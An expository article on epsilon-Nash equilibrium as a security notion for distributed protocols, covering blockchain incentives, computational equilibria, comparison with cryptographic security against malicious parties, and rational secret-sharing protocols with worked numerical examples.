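# Approximate Nash equilibrium as a security notion for distributed protocols

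## Honest play, deviation and the meaning of epsilon

In an approximate Nash equilibrium, or epsilon-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. When epsilon is zero, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Game theorists use the concept to predict what self-interested players will do, and designers of distributed protocols use it as a kind of safety claim, to argue that self-interested people will run the software as written.

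A distributed protocol is a set of rules that several computers, usually with different owners, follow to carry out a joint task by exchanging messages. The task may be rebuilding a secret key from its pieces, relaying a video stream or keeping a common ledger of payments. Each owner controls one machine and can change what runs on it. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022) notes that participation in blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies, is voluntary, that the software is open source, and that nothing prevents participants from modifying it and dealing with the other parties as before. Older work on agreement between computers mostly dealt with machines that crash or behave arbitrarily. Because Bitcoin pays its participants, it raised the question of whether they have an incentive to follow the rules.

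### From protocol to game

In the simplest kind of game, all players choose an action at the same time, and a utility function assigns each player a number for every combination of actions. A protocol is more complicated because it runs over time, on a network that may lose messages, and its programs make random choices. Karakostas and colleagues model all this as a game as follows.

The players are the parties P₁ to Pₙ. Each holds a fraction of the power to participate, which may consist of votes, computing power or coins, and the fractions add up to one. Time is divided into slots. A strategy is a program that specifies what a party does next after any possible history. The protocol supplies the honest strategy, and every other strategy counts as a deviation, including one that only withholds an occasional message and one that switches the machine off.

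An environment and a router determine whatever the parties do not choose. The environment provides inputs and determines when each party acts. The router represents the network. It collects the messages of each slot and determines when, and in what order, they arrive. Karakostas and colleagues use a synchronous router that delivers everything by the end of the slot, a lossy one that drops each message with a fixed probability, and a uniform one that shuffles the order of delivery. The router has no utility, but it can affect the result of an analysis, because a deviation that is unprofitable when every message arrives may be profitable when some are lost.

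Fix the programs, the environment, the router and all the random choices, and exactly one run of the protocol follows. The utility function turns that run into a number for each party, and the average over the random choices is the party's expected utility. What should the number count? *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting* (2025) lists the options in the blockchain literature:

- absolute rewards, the amount a party earns
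- absolute profit, which is that amount minus costs
- relative rewards, the party's share of everything the system pays out
- relative profit, the share minus costs
- deposits and penalties
- external rewards such as bribes

The choice is an assumption about people, so nobody can determine the right one from the code alone. Katz, in *Bridging Game Theory and Cryptography*, doubts that a protocol designer can always claim to know the users' utilities. Even a simple fine can have the opposite of its intended effect. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game-theoretic tools for cryptocurrencies, describes a nursery that began to fine parents who collected their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they did not return to their old habits when the nursery dropped it.

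### The inequality

Write Π for the honest strategy and Π₋ᵢ for the situation in which everybody except party i runs it. The honest profile, in which all n parties run Π, is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium if

Uᵢ(Π, Π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(S, Π₋ᵢ) − ε  for every party i and every strategy S.

The left side is party i's expected utility when every party complies. The right side is its expected utility when it runs some other program S and the remaining n − 1 parties still comply. The number ε is the largest gain from deviating that the definition allows. Karakostas and colleagues require ε to be zero or more. They also give a weaker definition, under which parties may deviate as long as they never commit a specified infraction, such as abstaining.

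A small game from Katz illustrates the inequality. Two players each choose C or D. If both choose C, each gets 2. A player who switches to D while the other stays with C gets 3. Both playing C is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, because a player gains 1 by switching, but it is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium for every ε ≥ 1.

The symbol Π₋ᵢ stands for the other parties' whole programs, including how they would react if they noticed a deviation. That reaction may be one that no self-interested party would carry out. In another of Katz's examples, a seller names a high or a low price and a buyer then accepts or refuses. If the buyer's program refuses every high price, the seller does best to ask the low one, and the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. Yet a buyer who faced the high price would get 1 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Game theorists call this an empty threat. The same problem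 arises in cryptographic protocols. A protocol that relies on honest parties to punish cheats, even when punishing leaves them worse off, can satisfy the plain inequality and still be fragile. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen (2010), in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, define a stricter "threat-free" equilibrium to exclude empty threats.

### Units, and the case for ignoring small gains

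Epsilon in the formula above is additive, so it has the same unit as utility, and changing the unit changes the number. A deviation worth half a dollar is within a bound of 1 when the analyst counts in dollars, but the same deviation exceeds that bound when the analyst counts in cents, because the gain is then 50. An additive epsilon therefore means little until one knows what an honest party earns.

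A multiplicative epsilon bounds the gain as a fraction of the honest utility. For positive utilities the condition is Uᵢ(S, Π₋ᵢ) ≤ (1 + ε) · Uᵢ(Π, Π₋ᵢ). Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect this condition, because the same factor multiplies both sides, but adding a constant to them does. Suppose a party receives a reward of 100 a day by complying and 100.5 by deviating. If utility is reward, the gain is 0.5%. If utility is profit and running the machine costs 95 a day either way, the party makes 5 by complying and 5.5 by deviating, a gain of 10%. If the honest utility is zero, any gain exceeds every multiplicative bound. If it is negative, (1 + ε) times the honest utility is less than the honest utility, so the allowed gain has to be ε times the absolute value.

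Because participants have costs, it also matters whether the strategy set includes staying away. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (2020) lists a "participation constraint" among the conditions that an economic design may have to meet, which requires that joining leave nobody worse off than not joining. A party that loses 3 a day by complying could gain 3 by switching off, but the epsilon-Nash inequality counts this gain only if switching off is one of the strategies S.

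Karakostas and colleagues treat epsilon as a threshold, the gain above which a party changes its program. Several things can contribute to this threshold. Somebody has to find the deviation, write the code and test it. The altered program may contain a bug, which costs money on a ledger that fines faulty behaviour. Expected utility treats a certain 100 as equal to a coin toss between 0 and 200, an assumption that Katz considers generally unrealistic, and a cautious owner will want a premium before swapping a steady income for a variable one. Some people may comply out of altruism or laziness. Designers can use this slack deliberately. The streaming system FlightPath, for example, was designed to allow a possible gain of 10% from cheating.

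For software, these reasons are weaker than they look, because one person can write a deviation once and publish it for everybody, while the gain recurs with every run. Epsilon must be stated per period, since a tolerance of one coin per year is very different from one coin per block of transactions. The effort of switching has to be spread over the same period.

### Efficient programs and negligible gains

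Cryptographers, by contrast, accept a positive epsilon because they cannot eliminate it. In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (2000), Dodis, Halevi and Rabin set out to replace a trusted mediator, who privately recommends a move to each of two players, with a cryptographic protocol that the players run themselves. But a player can always try to guess the other's secret key. The guess has a tiny probability of success, and success may bring an advantage. A program that makes one guess and otherwise complies can therefore do slightly better than the honest program, which rules out an exact equilibrium.

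Their solution, the computational Nash equilibrium, changes the definition in two ways. It requires both honest strategies and deviations to be efficient, meaning that their number of steps is at most polynomial in the security parameter k, which sets key lengths and similar quantities. It also allows a deviation to gain up to a negligible amount, meaning one that is smaller than the inverse of every polynomial in k once k is large enough. For example, 2⁻ᵏ is negligible, and at k = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

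A game that Gradwohl and colleagues describe shows why the limit on computing power is needed. It uses a one-way permutation f, a function that rearranges the strings of n bits and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The first player picks a string x and sends f(x). The second player replies with a string z, and gets 1 if z equals x and −1 otherwise. With unlimited computing power the second player can always find x, and so wins in every Nash equilibrium. An efficient program that finds x with probability p has an expected payoff of −1 + 2p. By assumption p is negligible, so the program gains at most a negligible amount over replying at random. Random play by both players is therefore a computational Nash equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium when computing power is unlimited.

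Keeping the limit on computing but dropping the small allowance does not work either. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) considers players who try to recover a value s from an encoding that no efficient program can undo. For any efficient program a player runs, another efficient program does the same and then makes a few more guesses, which gives it a slightly better chance of finding s. No efficient program is best, so the game has no equilibrium unless one disregards negligible improvements.

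A negligible chance of breaking the cryptography does not guarantee a negligible epsilon, because the expected gain from deviating also depends on the size of the prize. *Colordag* (2023), which proposes a blockchain protocol, makes the link explicit. If there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that no deviation helps in a run, and all utilities lie between m and M, then the profile is an (M − m)ε-Nash equilibrium. This bound requires utilities to have a ceiling. If utilities range from zero to a million coins and the failure probability is one in a billion, the additive bound is a thousandth of a coin.

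In *Pseudo-Equilibria*, Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues (2025) consider payoffs with no upper bound. A prize of 2ᵏ won with probability 2⁻ᵏ has an expected value of 1 however large k is, and it can upset both exact and approximate equilibria. Such prizes can lead players to do more than add some codebreaking to honest play. The paper constructs an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium with perfect cryptography, but with real cryptography bidders do better by bidding untruthfully to exploit events that almost never occur. Its alternative, the pseudo-Nash equilibrium, replaces expected values with a comparison between the average payoff from m independent runs of the honest program and the average from m runs of the deviation. The profile passes if the deviation's probability of coming out ahead is at most ε higher than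 the honest program's, with a tie counting for both. When m is polynomial in the security parameter, events of negligible probability will hardly ever occur in these runs.

This seems a fair description of a party who can experience only a limited number of runs. But anyone who adopts it can make no claim about an attacker who knowingly accepts a small chance of a very large gain, and such an attacker is not far-fetched on a payment ledger. How much this matters depends on whether the application actually offers gains that large.

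### When every deviation costs something

Epsilon can also be negative. If ε = −δ with δ > 0, the inequality becomes Uᵢ(Π, Π₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(S, Π₋ᵢ) + δ, so a deviator always loses at least δ. An equilibrium is called a strict Nash equilibrium if every deviation brings some loss, however small. Fuchsbauer, Katz and Naccache explain in *Efficient Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* that a strict Nash equilibrium gives parties an incentive not to deviate, rather than just no incentive to deviate. They have to be careful about what counts as deviating, because a party can always replace the honest program with another that sends exactly the same messages, without losing anything.

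In a plain equilibrium, complying and cheating may yield the same utility, in which case the inequality holds with ε = 0 but gives nobody a reason to comply. A game may also have several equilibria, some of them dishonest. People cheat out of spite or revenge too, motives that the utility function may well omit. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, gives these reasons for requiring that deviation bring a fixed loss of δ. The paper's requirement is stronger than the inequality above because each member of any deviating group up to a certain size must bear the loss, and must bear it in every outcome the deviation can lead to, not merely on average.

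Schwartzbach calculates the deposits needed for such a margin in an internet sale where the parcel costs 100 and is worth 50 to the seller, and an arbiter who errs in one case out of ten settles disputes. To make cheating cost at least 100, the buyer must deposit 225 and the seller about 56. In general, the largest punishment must grow at least in proportion to δ. Such deposits protect against motives that nobody modelled, but only up to δ, so a briber who offers more will still find people willing to cheat.

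### Security against malicious parties

The standard definition of security in cryptography does not use utilities. An adversary controls at most t of the n parties and can make them behave arbitrarily. The analyst assigns no value to the adversary's success because, according to *SoK*, security should ideally hold against any adversary, whatever its goals.

Cryptographers define security by comparing the protocol with an imaginary service. In this ideal world, every party gives its input to a trusted party that nobody can corrupt, which computes the result and returns each party's output. The protocol is secure if, for every efficient adversary that attacks the real protocol, some adversary in the ideal world achieves the same effect, meaning that the outputs of the adversary and the honest parties, taken together, have practically the same distribution in both worlds. A malicious party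 in the ideal world can do little beyond choosing its own input, so it can do little more in the real one. In a sealed-bid auction, this means that the losing bids stay secret, the highest bid wins, and nobody can make a bid depend on a rival's bid, even without seeing it.

If fewer than a third of the parties may be malicious, or fewer than half when the parties can also broadcast, protocols exist that compute any function and guarantee everybody an output. If half or more may be malicious, that guarantee is impossible in general. The ideal service also doesn't check that inputs are true, so two people who compare salaries in secret can each overstate their own.

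| | Epsilon-Nash equilibrium | Security against malicious parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who deviates | any single party | any set of up to t parties under one adversary |
| What the others do | all n − 1 comply | at least n − t comply |
| Motive | a gain in a stated utility function | any or none |
| What has a bound | the deviator's gain | the gap between the real run and the ideal service, including what honest parties receive |

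Katz calls the game-theoretic and cryptographic viewpoints "incomparable". The game-theoretic viewpoint assumes that parties comply only when it benefits them, but it does not require the protocol to withstand behaviour that harms the party engaging in it. The cryptographic viewpoint assumes that some parties comply even against their own interest, but it allows the rest to be arbitrarily destructive.

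A security proof does not necessarily establish an equilibrium, and Psomas and colleagues explain why. Assumptions about the state of the world, such as the hardness of a certain computation, carry over to a game among selfish players, with their own notion of equilibrium. But a proof that assumes something about behaviour, such as an honest majority, takes for granted what an equilibrium would have to establish. Miners on a blockchain that is secure under an honest majority may still profit from manipulating timestamps or rewards, and if enough of them do, the majority will no longer be honest.

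Two parties who cannot gain by deviating separately may still gain by deviating together, and Katz notes that a Nash equilibrium in general offers no protection against this. Naderi and Gramoli (2026), in *STAKE*, therefore use a stronger condition for their ledger, which accounts for a coalition of rational parties that may also have malicious helpers.

### Two protocols and one bound

An invented example separates a deviator's gain from the harm to others. Ten parties run a protocol, and each earns 100 if all comply. In protocol A, a party that deviates alone earns 100.5 and the other nine earn nothing. In protocol B, a party that deviates alone earns 105 and the others still earn 100 each. In both protocols, utility is the amount earned, no other deviation increases the deviator's earnings, and ε = 1.

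With epsilon set to 1, Protocol A is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium because a deviator gains only 0.5, but Protocol B is not because a deviator gains 5. A multiplicative bound of 1% gives the same results, since the gains are 0.5% and 5%. Yet a single deviation in A reduces total earnings from 1,000 to 100.5, while one in B raises them to 1,005. Epsilon limits only the deviator's gain, so the definition does not count the 900 that the others lose in A.

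A smaller epsilon would not fix this. If protocol A is changed so that the deviator ends up with 99.5, the honest profile becomes a strict equilibrium with a margin of 0.5, but anyone with a grudge can still wipe out 900 at a cost of half a coin. A faulty machine might do the same by accident. The original version is slightly worse, because an owner willing to deviate for a gain of half a coin would do it for profit.

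Protocol A fails with a single malicious party when compared with an ideal service that pays each party 100. Whether protocol B fails depends on how the service is specified. If the service must pay everyone exactly 100, a payment of 105 violates the specification. A designer who cares only about what honest parties receive could specify a service that allows the extra 5, and B would then pass. Neither definition covers the case in which all ten parties of protocol B deviate at once, which we should expect because B is not an equilibrium.

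The verdicts also depend on the choice of utility. Suppose the parties care about relative reward, their share of everything paid out. Each starts with 10%. The deviator in protocol A ends up with all the remaining reward, a share of 100%, while the deviator in protocol B gets 105 out of 1,005, or about 10.4%. If ε is one percentage point, A fails and B passes.

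## Rational secret sharing: equilibrium when the last message can be withheld

Secret sharing divides a secret among n parties so that any m of them can rebuild it, while fewer than m learn nothing about it. In Adi Shamir's 1979 scheme, a dealer chooses a random polynomial f of degree at most m − 1 whose value at zero is the secret, and gives party i the share f(i). Suppose two people must open a safe together and the code is 4821. With m = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. Working modulo the prime 10,007, the dealer might choose f(x) = 4821 + 3000x and hand out f(1) = 7821 and f(2) = 814. The two shares together determine the line and therefore the code, but one share alone reveals nothing about the code, because each possible code is the value at zero of exactly one line through that share's point.

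To recover the secret, the parties announce their shares to each other. Cryptographers usually assume that at least m of them are honest and will do so. Halpern and Teague (2004), in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, assumed instead that every party is rational and has these preferences:

- its utility depends only on which parties learn the secret
- it would rather learn the secret than not, whoever else learns it
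- if its own knowledge is the same either way, it would rather have fewer others learn the secret

In the two-party case, a party's utility is U⁺ if it alone learns the secret, U if both learn it and U⁻ if neither does, with U⁺ > U > U⁻ (here 100, 10 and 0). The dealer signs the shares, so a party cannot pass off a false share and can cheat only by withholding its own.

### Why nobody sends the last share

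If both parties announce their shares at the same time, each gets 10. A party that withholds its share while the other announces can open the safe alone and gets 100. The honest profile is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε is at least 90. The same incentive to withhold arises whenever exactly m parties take part, where m is the number of shares needed to recover the secret, because the others then can't recover it without every share.

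When more than m parties take part, announcing is a Nash equilibrium because one missing share makes no difference, but it is a poor one. Gordon and Katz (2006) point out in *Rational Secret Sharing, Revisited* that silence is never worse for a party than announcing, and is better if exactly m − 1 others announce. In other words, silence weakly dominates announcing, so a party with any doubt about what the others will do has a reason to keep quiet. Universal silence is also an equilibrium. Halpern and Teague therefore looked for equilibria that survive the repeated removal of all weakly dominated strategies.

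A longer exchange with several sets of shares doesn't help if everybody knows that it will end by round b. In round b nobody fears later punishment, so nobody sends anything useful. The same reasoning then applies to round b − 1, and so on back to round 1, an argument called backward induction. Halpern and Teague proved that, with the preferences above, nobody learns the secret in any equilibrium of the kind they wanted if the protocol has a commonly known limit on its length. They proved the same for computing any non-constant function of the parties' private inputs. All the standard protocols for that task, including those that withstand malicious parties, have such a limit.

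### Backward induction with a small tolerance

Backward induction requires players to take every gain, however small. Roy Radner's 1980 article *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* considers firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and are content to come close to their best responses. The prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of this tolerance with simpler numbers.

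Two players meet for 100 rounds and each time choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Let the honest strategy be conditional cooperation: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect in every remaining round. Two players who comply earn 300 each, an average of 3 per round. A player who defects for the first time in round k, and then keeps defecting, earns

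3(k − 1) + 5 + (100 − k).

The total payoff from first defecting in round k is largest at k = 100, where it equals 302. Defecting one round earlier gives 300, the same as complying, and defecting earlier still gives less. The best deviation thus raises the average payoff from 3 to 3.02, so conditional cooperation is a 0.02-equilibrium in average payoff.

Yet in every exact Nash equilibrium both players defect in all 100 rounds. In the last round, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, and no later round remains in which to punish it. Suppose that both players will defect from some round onwards. Each then gets 1 per round. A player can always secure that much by defecting, so no threat can lower it, and nothing deters defection in the round before. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* makes the same argument but notes that it applies only to what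 the players actually do in equilibrium. Their strategies may still include cooperation after events that never happen.

So a tolerance of 0.02 makes the difference between full cooperation and none. But the same tolerance cannot make a fixed-length secret-sharing protocol work, because the parties learn the secret once rather than accumulating payoffs round by round. Withholding the decisive share gains 90 whether the protocol lasts one round or a hundred. Dividing that gain by the number of rounds would only make it look smaller, so designers had to remove the known last round.

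### Fake rounds and a real one

Halpern and Teague used coin tosses to reach an equilibrium, but only for three or more parties, and they believed it was impossible for two. Gordon and Katz found that the impossibility argument unnecessarily assumed that the dealer always hands out shares of the true secret. Their two-party protocol drops this assumption.

1. At the start of each iteration, the dealer issues fresh shares. With probability β these are shares of the true secret, and with probability 1 − β they are shares of a value that cannot be the secret. If the code has four digits, any number from 10,000 to 10,006 will do.
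2. The parties announce their shares simultaneously. A single share looks the same in both cases, so neither party knows beforehand whether the iteration is real.
3. If the result is a possible secret, they have found it and stop. If it is an impossible value, they go on to the next iteration.
4. If one party kept quiet, the other never announces a share again.

A party that withholds its share in some iteration learns the secret alone with probability β. Otherwise it has used up its chance and never learns it. Complying brings U for certain in the end, so complying is better if

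U > β · U⁺ + (1 − β) · U⁻, or equivalently β < (U − U⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻).

With utilities of 100, 10 and 0, β must be below 0.1. At β = 0.05, the parties need 20 iterations on average, and a party that withholds expects 5 instead of 10. At β = 0.2, a party that withholds expects 20, so the protocol fails. The comparison is the same in every iteration because the parties learn nothing from past fake rounds about when the real one will come. A tolerance of ε = 1 would allow β to rise to 0.11, but this is only a small improvement, since it cuts the average from just over 10 iterations to about 9.

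Halpern and Teague's three-party protocol is slower. Each party tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability α, and together they compute only whether the number of 1s is odd. If it is, the parties whose own coins show 1 announce their shares. Such a party cannot tell whether the other two coins both show 1 or both show 0. Staying silent would give it the secret in the first case, but would end the protocol before it learned the secret in the second. With the same utilities, α must be below 0.25. The parties learn the secret only when all three coins show 1, so they need more than 64 iterations on average.

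The inequality ignores the chance that a party guesses the secret. Fuchsbauer and colleagues count a party as having learned the secret if it outputs the right value, even by guessing. If the secret is a single bit, a party can expect a utility of 50 by tossing a coin, so it has no reason to take part. With the utilities above, taking part is better than guessing only if the secret has more than ten equally likely values. A blind guess at a four-digit code, which has 10,000 possible values, has an expected utility of only 0.01.

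Needing a dealer for every iteration defeats much of the purpose of secret sharing. Gordon and Katz replace the dealer with a secure computation that the parties run at the start of each iteration. They input their original signed shares, and the computation returns fresh shares of either the secret or an impossible value. The computation must withstand a malicious party, so the equilibrium depends partly on ordinary cryptographic security.

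Kol and Naor, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, object that this version still has a last round. Suppose each party tries one key per iteration against the encrypted messages of the first computation, while sending exactly what the honest program would send. Once a party has tried every key, it can read the secret without help and has no further reason to cooperate. Backward induction then runs from that round to the first.

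With 128-bit keys, that round is number 2¹²⁸. At β = 0.05, the chance of getting past even 1,000 iterations is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so a single party gains almost nothing by preparing for the end while the other complies. The objection is to the assumption that the other party will comply, so the bound on unilateral gains still holds. It is persuasive only if the parties believe that everybody will follow the induction through an astronomical number of steps. Kol and Naor nevertheless met the objection with a protocol in which the encrypted messages of a fake iteration contain no information about the secret, so even unlimited computing power could not extract any.

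### When one party has to speak last

All of these protocols need simultaneous announcements. On an ordinary network, a party can wait for the other's share before deciding whether to send its own, and if both wait, neither sends a share.

*Games For Exchanging Information* (Kol and Naor, 2008) proves that without simultaneous messages, two parties have no exact Nash equilibrium in which both learn the secret. Only one party sends at a time, and it learns nothing from its own message, so one party must become certain of the secret before the other. At that moment the other party still considers a different value possible, so the first party could have sent the same messages while holding a different share. The first party can now continue as if it held such a share. If it picks a suitable one, the other party ends up with the wrong secret. If it picks badly and the other party notices, it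 loses nothing, because it already knows the secret. The deviation therefore has a positive expected gain, however small.

The best one can do is make the gain from withholding the last message tiny, and Kol and Naor do so with an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. The dealer gives each party a list of candidate secrets. The shorter list is an exact copy of the beginning of the longer one, and the true secret is the first entry that appears only on the longer list. The lengths are random, and neither party knows at the outset which list it holds. The dealer disguises the entries so that a party can read the next one only with information that the other party sends in the round before.

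In each round, the parties send their next entries in an order that the dealer chose at random and wrote into the lists. In the decisive round, the holder of the long list goes first. It cannot tell that this round is decisive, so it sends its entry as usual. The other party, having reached the end of its list, learns the secret and stays silent. The first party infers from this silence that the last entry was the true one.

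The party with the short list could try to send a forged entry instead of staying silent, to make the other party continue. To prevent this, the dealer attaches a tag to each genuine message and gives the other party a way to check it, so a forger has to guess the tag. If no payoff exceeds 100 and the designer wants ε to be one millionth, a forgery must succeed with probability at most one in 100 million, and a random tag of about 27 bits is enough. Each extra bit halves ε. The scheme assumes nothing about the parties' computing power, but it needs lists with no maximum length, though their average length is finite.

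Fuchsbauer and colleagues later avoided simultaneous messages in another way. In their protocol, the parties learn whether a round was the real one only in the next round, when both already have what they need to reconstruct the secret. The shares are short, and an efficient program can gain only negligibly by deviating. But the protocol fails if a party can test a candidate secret by itself. If the secret is the code to a safe, for example, a party standing in front of the safe can try each code as it appears, recognise the real round at once and stop replying. The list scheme has the same weakness, and no two-party protocol without simultaneous messages can avoid it.

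### Small average gains and rare opportunities

An epsilon bound usually limits a party's expected gain from deviating, averaged over all possible runs before the run begins. Suppose a flaw in the list scheme reveals the decisive round to one party in one run out of 100,000, and that party can then gain 90 by keeping quiet. The average gain is 0.0009, so the honest profile can still be a 0.001-equilibrium, even though a party that sees the flaw can gain 90. In general, if a history occurs with probability p when everyone complies, the bound limits the gain available after that history only to ε/p.

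Kol and Naor therefore require their equilibrium to be "everlasting". After every history that can occur while all parties comply, complying from then on must still be within ε of the best response, given what the party knows by then. Exact equilibria meet this condition, because if a party could do better by deviating after some history that occurs with positive probability, a program that complied until then and deviated afterwards would do better on average. Approximate equilibria may not meet it.

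Dani, Movahedi and Saia had earlier designed an epsilon-equilibrium for large groups, but a rare but recognisable event in that protocol gave some parties a reason to deviate once they noticed it. *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing* (2012) presents a revised protocol that is an exact equilibrium for three or more parties, without simultaneous messages, when recovering the secret requires every party's share. The parties pass messages over private channels arranged as a tree. A party that successfully forges a message after learning the secret still cannot keep the secret from the others, so the small chance of a successful forgery no longer adds an epsilon.

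Averaging over time can also hide a gain. In the 100-round prisoner's dilemma, compliant players always reach the last round, so the gain from defecting there doesn't depend on a rare event. Defecting raises the player's remaining payoff from 3 to 5, an increase of two thirds. The gain appears as only 0.02 because the calculation averages the extra 2 over all 100 rounds, 99 of which are already over. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2002), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, measure the gain at the point where the player deviates. Any equilibrium that passes this stricter test also passes Radner's, but not the other way round. Measuring at the point of deviation seems more sensible for a protocol whose participants can change their software at any time.

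### Threats that parties would carry out

The everlasting condition covers only histories in which everyone has complied so far, so it does not test what the parties do after a deviation. Gordon and Katz's protocol depends on that behavior. If one party stays silent, the other is supposed to stay silent forever, even though it may then never learn the secret.

The second party might not actually stay silent forever. If it forgives one missing announcement, then at β = 0.05 the first party can withhold its share once without risk. The first party gets 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise carries on and gets 10, an average of 14.5, so the equilibrium no longer holds. Permanent silence is at least consistent with self-interest, because a party that expects the other to stay silent gains nothing by speaking. But after a withheld share in a fake round, both would do better by agreeing to start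 again, and the equilibrium depends on their not doing so.

Gradwohl and colleagues looked for a general way to exclude threats that nobody would carry out. The usual remedy in game theory is subgame perfection, which requires every player's strategy to be a best response after every possible history. This is too strict for cryptographic protocols, because after any particular encrypted message, some program has the right key built in and does better than the honest program. Requiring good play only after most histories is too weak, as a variant of their game with the one-way permutation f shows.

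The second player still gains 1 for guessing x correctly and loses 1 otherwise, and the first player now gets the opposite payoff. But if both send the special message 0, each gets 2, and if only one sends it, each loses 2. Suppose both players choose at random among the other messages. Then the first player gets almost 1, and the second player's program never replies with 0. If the first player sends 0 instead, a sensible second player will also send 0, since that gives 2 rather than −2. The first player should therefore send 0 and get 2. Random play passes the weaker test only because neither player ever sends 0.

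Gradwohl and colleagues adopted a definition that works backwards from the end of the game. A player faces an empty threat if it could raise its payoff by deviating at some point, assuming that play from then on contains no empty threats. An equilibrium without such threats is called threat-free. The definition allows a punishment that hurts the punisher, as long as the player it is meant to deter would not gain from the alternative.

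Some protocols for exchanging secrets need hardly any punishment. Suppose each of two parties holds one bit, and the secret is whether the bits differ. In a gradual-release protocol, they exchange information in such small steps that a party that stops early is at most ε more likely to know the secret than the other. Stopping early therefore gains it at most a constant multiple of ε. Gradwohl and colleagues observe that such a protocol is an approximate equilibrium and also approximately threat-free. Unlike in many protocols, a small ε also limits the harm to the other party, who can guess the secret almost as well. However, ε shrinks only as an inverse power of the number of rounds, so it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

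### What the designer must know about the parties

To choose β, a designer has to know how much a party would value being the only one to learn the secret. Parties may not know this value themselves, and they have no particular reason to report it truthfully. At β = 0.05, with U = 10 and U⁻ = 0, Gordon and Katz's protocol stops being an equilibrium once U⁺ exceeds 200.

Asharov and Lindell, in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, asked whether a better two-party protocol could work for every value of U⁺, and proved that none can, even with simultaneous messages. Write U⁻⁻ for a party's utility when only the other party learns the secret. The expected number of rounds must be greater than

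1 / (8√β), where β = (U − U⁻⁻) / (U⁺ − U⁻⁻),

using the smaller β if the parties' utilities differ. The reason is that a party can stop just before sending its message in any round, while still receiving the other's. For this to be unprofitable, no single message may put the recipient far ahead in its chance of knowing the secret. The larger the prize, the smaller each step must be, and the more steps the parties need to get from ignorance to knowledge. With U = 10 and U⁻⁻ = 0, no protocol that averages 20 rounds can be an equilibrium when U⁺ reaches 256,000.

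Asharov and Lindell also connect this question to security against malicious parties. Suppose a malicious program could learn the secret alone in one run out of 1,000 of a two-party protocol. If U⁺ were 11,000, a rational party running that program would expect at least 11, compared with 10 for complying, so the protocol would not be an equilibrium. A protocol that is an equilibrium for every U⁺ must therefore be fair even against a party that only wants to do damage. However, complete fairness of this kind is impossible for two parties without simultaneous messages.

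More is possible with larger groups. The journal version, *Utility dependence in correct and fair rational secret sharing* (2011), gives a single multiparty mechanism for all utility functions that grow no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter. The mechanism runs in a constant expected number of rounds and resists coalitions, which Abraham and colleagues had begun to study in 2006.

A second unknown is how much a party values deceiving the other. In the list scheme, a party that falls silent too early makes the other accept a false entry as the secret. It also loses its own chance to learn the secret, and Kol and Naor, who mention the problem, assume that no party would accept that loss. Asharov and Lindell consider this assumption unsafe, because a party may benefit if a rival acts on false information and loses its reputation. If deceiving the other party is worth 30 to a party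 that gets 10 from the honest outcome, the scheme is not an equilibrium, however long the tags are. A party with a grudge can do the same damage if it is willing to give up the 10.

Without simultaneous messages, no single two-party protocol can be an equilibrium for every value that a party might place on deceiving the other. If the designer knows that value, they can add rounds that only the second speaker knows are fake. A first speaker that stops in a fake round exposes itself and deceives nobody, so with enough of these rounds, attempting to deceive is no longer worthwhile.

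### Writing security as an equilibrium

In *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation* (2011), Asharov, Canetti and Hazay chose utilities that make equilibrium equivalent to a cryptographic property, instead of asking which utilities people have. They considered two parties who compute a deterministic function of their inputs. A party may stop at any time but otherwise follows the protocol. If it stops, the other party is notified and outputs its best guess. The honest strategy is never to stop. Once one party stops, the other has no decisions left, so it cannot threaten anything, and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

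To define privacy, one party's input is drawn at random from two values that lead to the same output. That party loses 1 if a guessing program, given everything the other party has seen, names the right value. If the party refuses to take part, the program can only guess at random, so the party's expected loss is 1/2. Taking part is then a computational Nash equilibrium, for every such pair of inputs and every efficient guessing program, exactly when no such program does noticeably better than chance. This is the usual cryptographic definition of privacy in this setting. The game assigns the loss to the owner of the data because rewarding the snooper instead would give the owner no reason to avoid a leaky protocol.

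For correctness, a party gets utility 1 if it outputs the right value or never takes part, and 0 if it outputs a wrong one. Never stopping early is an equilibrium exactly when the protocol computes the function correctly.

Fairness depends on what both parties know, so a party scores 1 if it predicts its own output correctly and the other does not, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Asharov and colleagues proved that, for protocols that compute the function correctly, the equilibrium condition is equivalent to a limit on the average score of any efficient adversary that may stop early, whatever its motives. Both conditions are equivalent to a form of gradual release, in which no round raises either party's chance of predicting its output by more than a negligible amount.

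This version of fairness is weaker than the standard cryptographic one because it lets the parties learn their outputs bit by bit, as long as neither gets ahead. It is still impossible to achieve if both parties must reliably receive the right answer, but it can be achieved if each receives the right answer with probability at most one half. In one such protocol, both parties get the right answer half the time and both get a wrong one otherwise.

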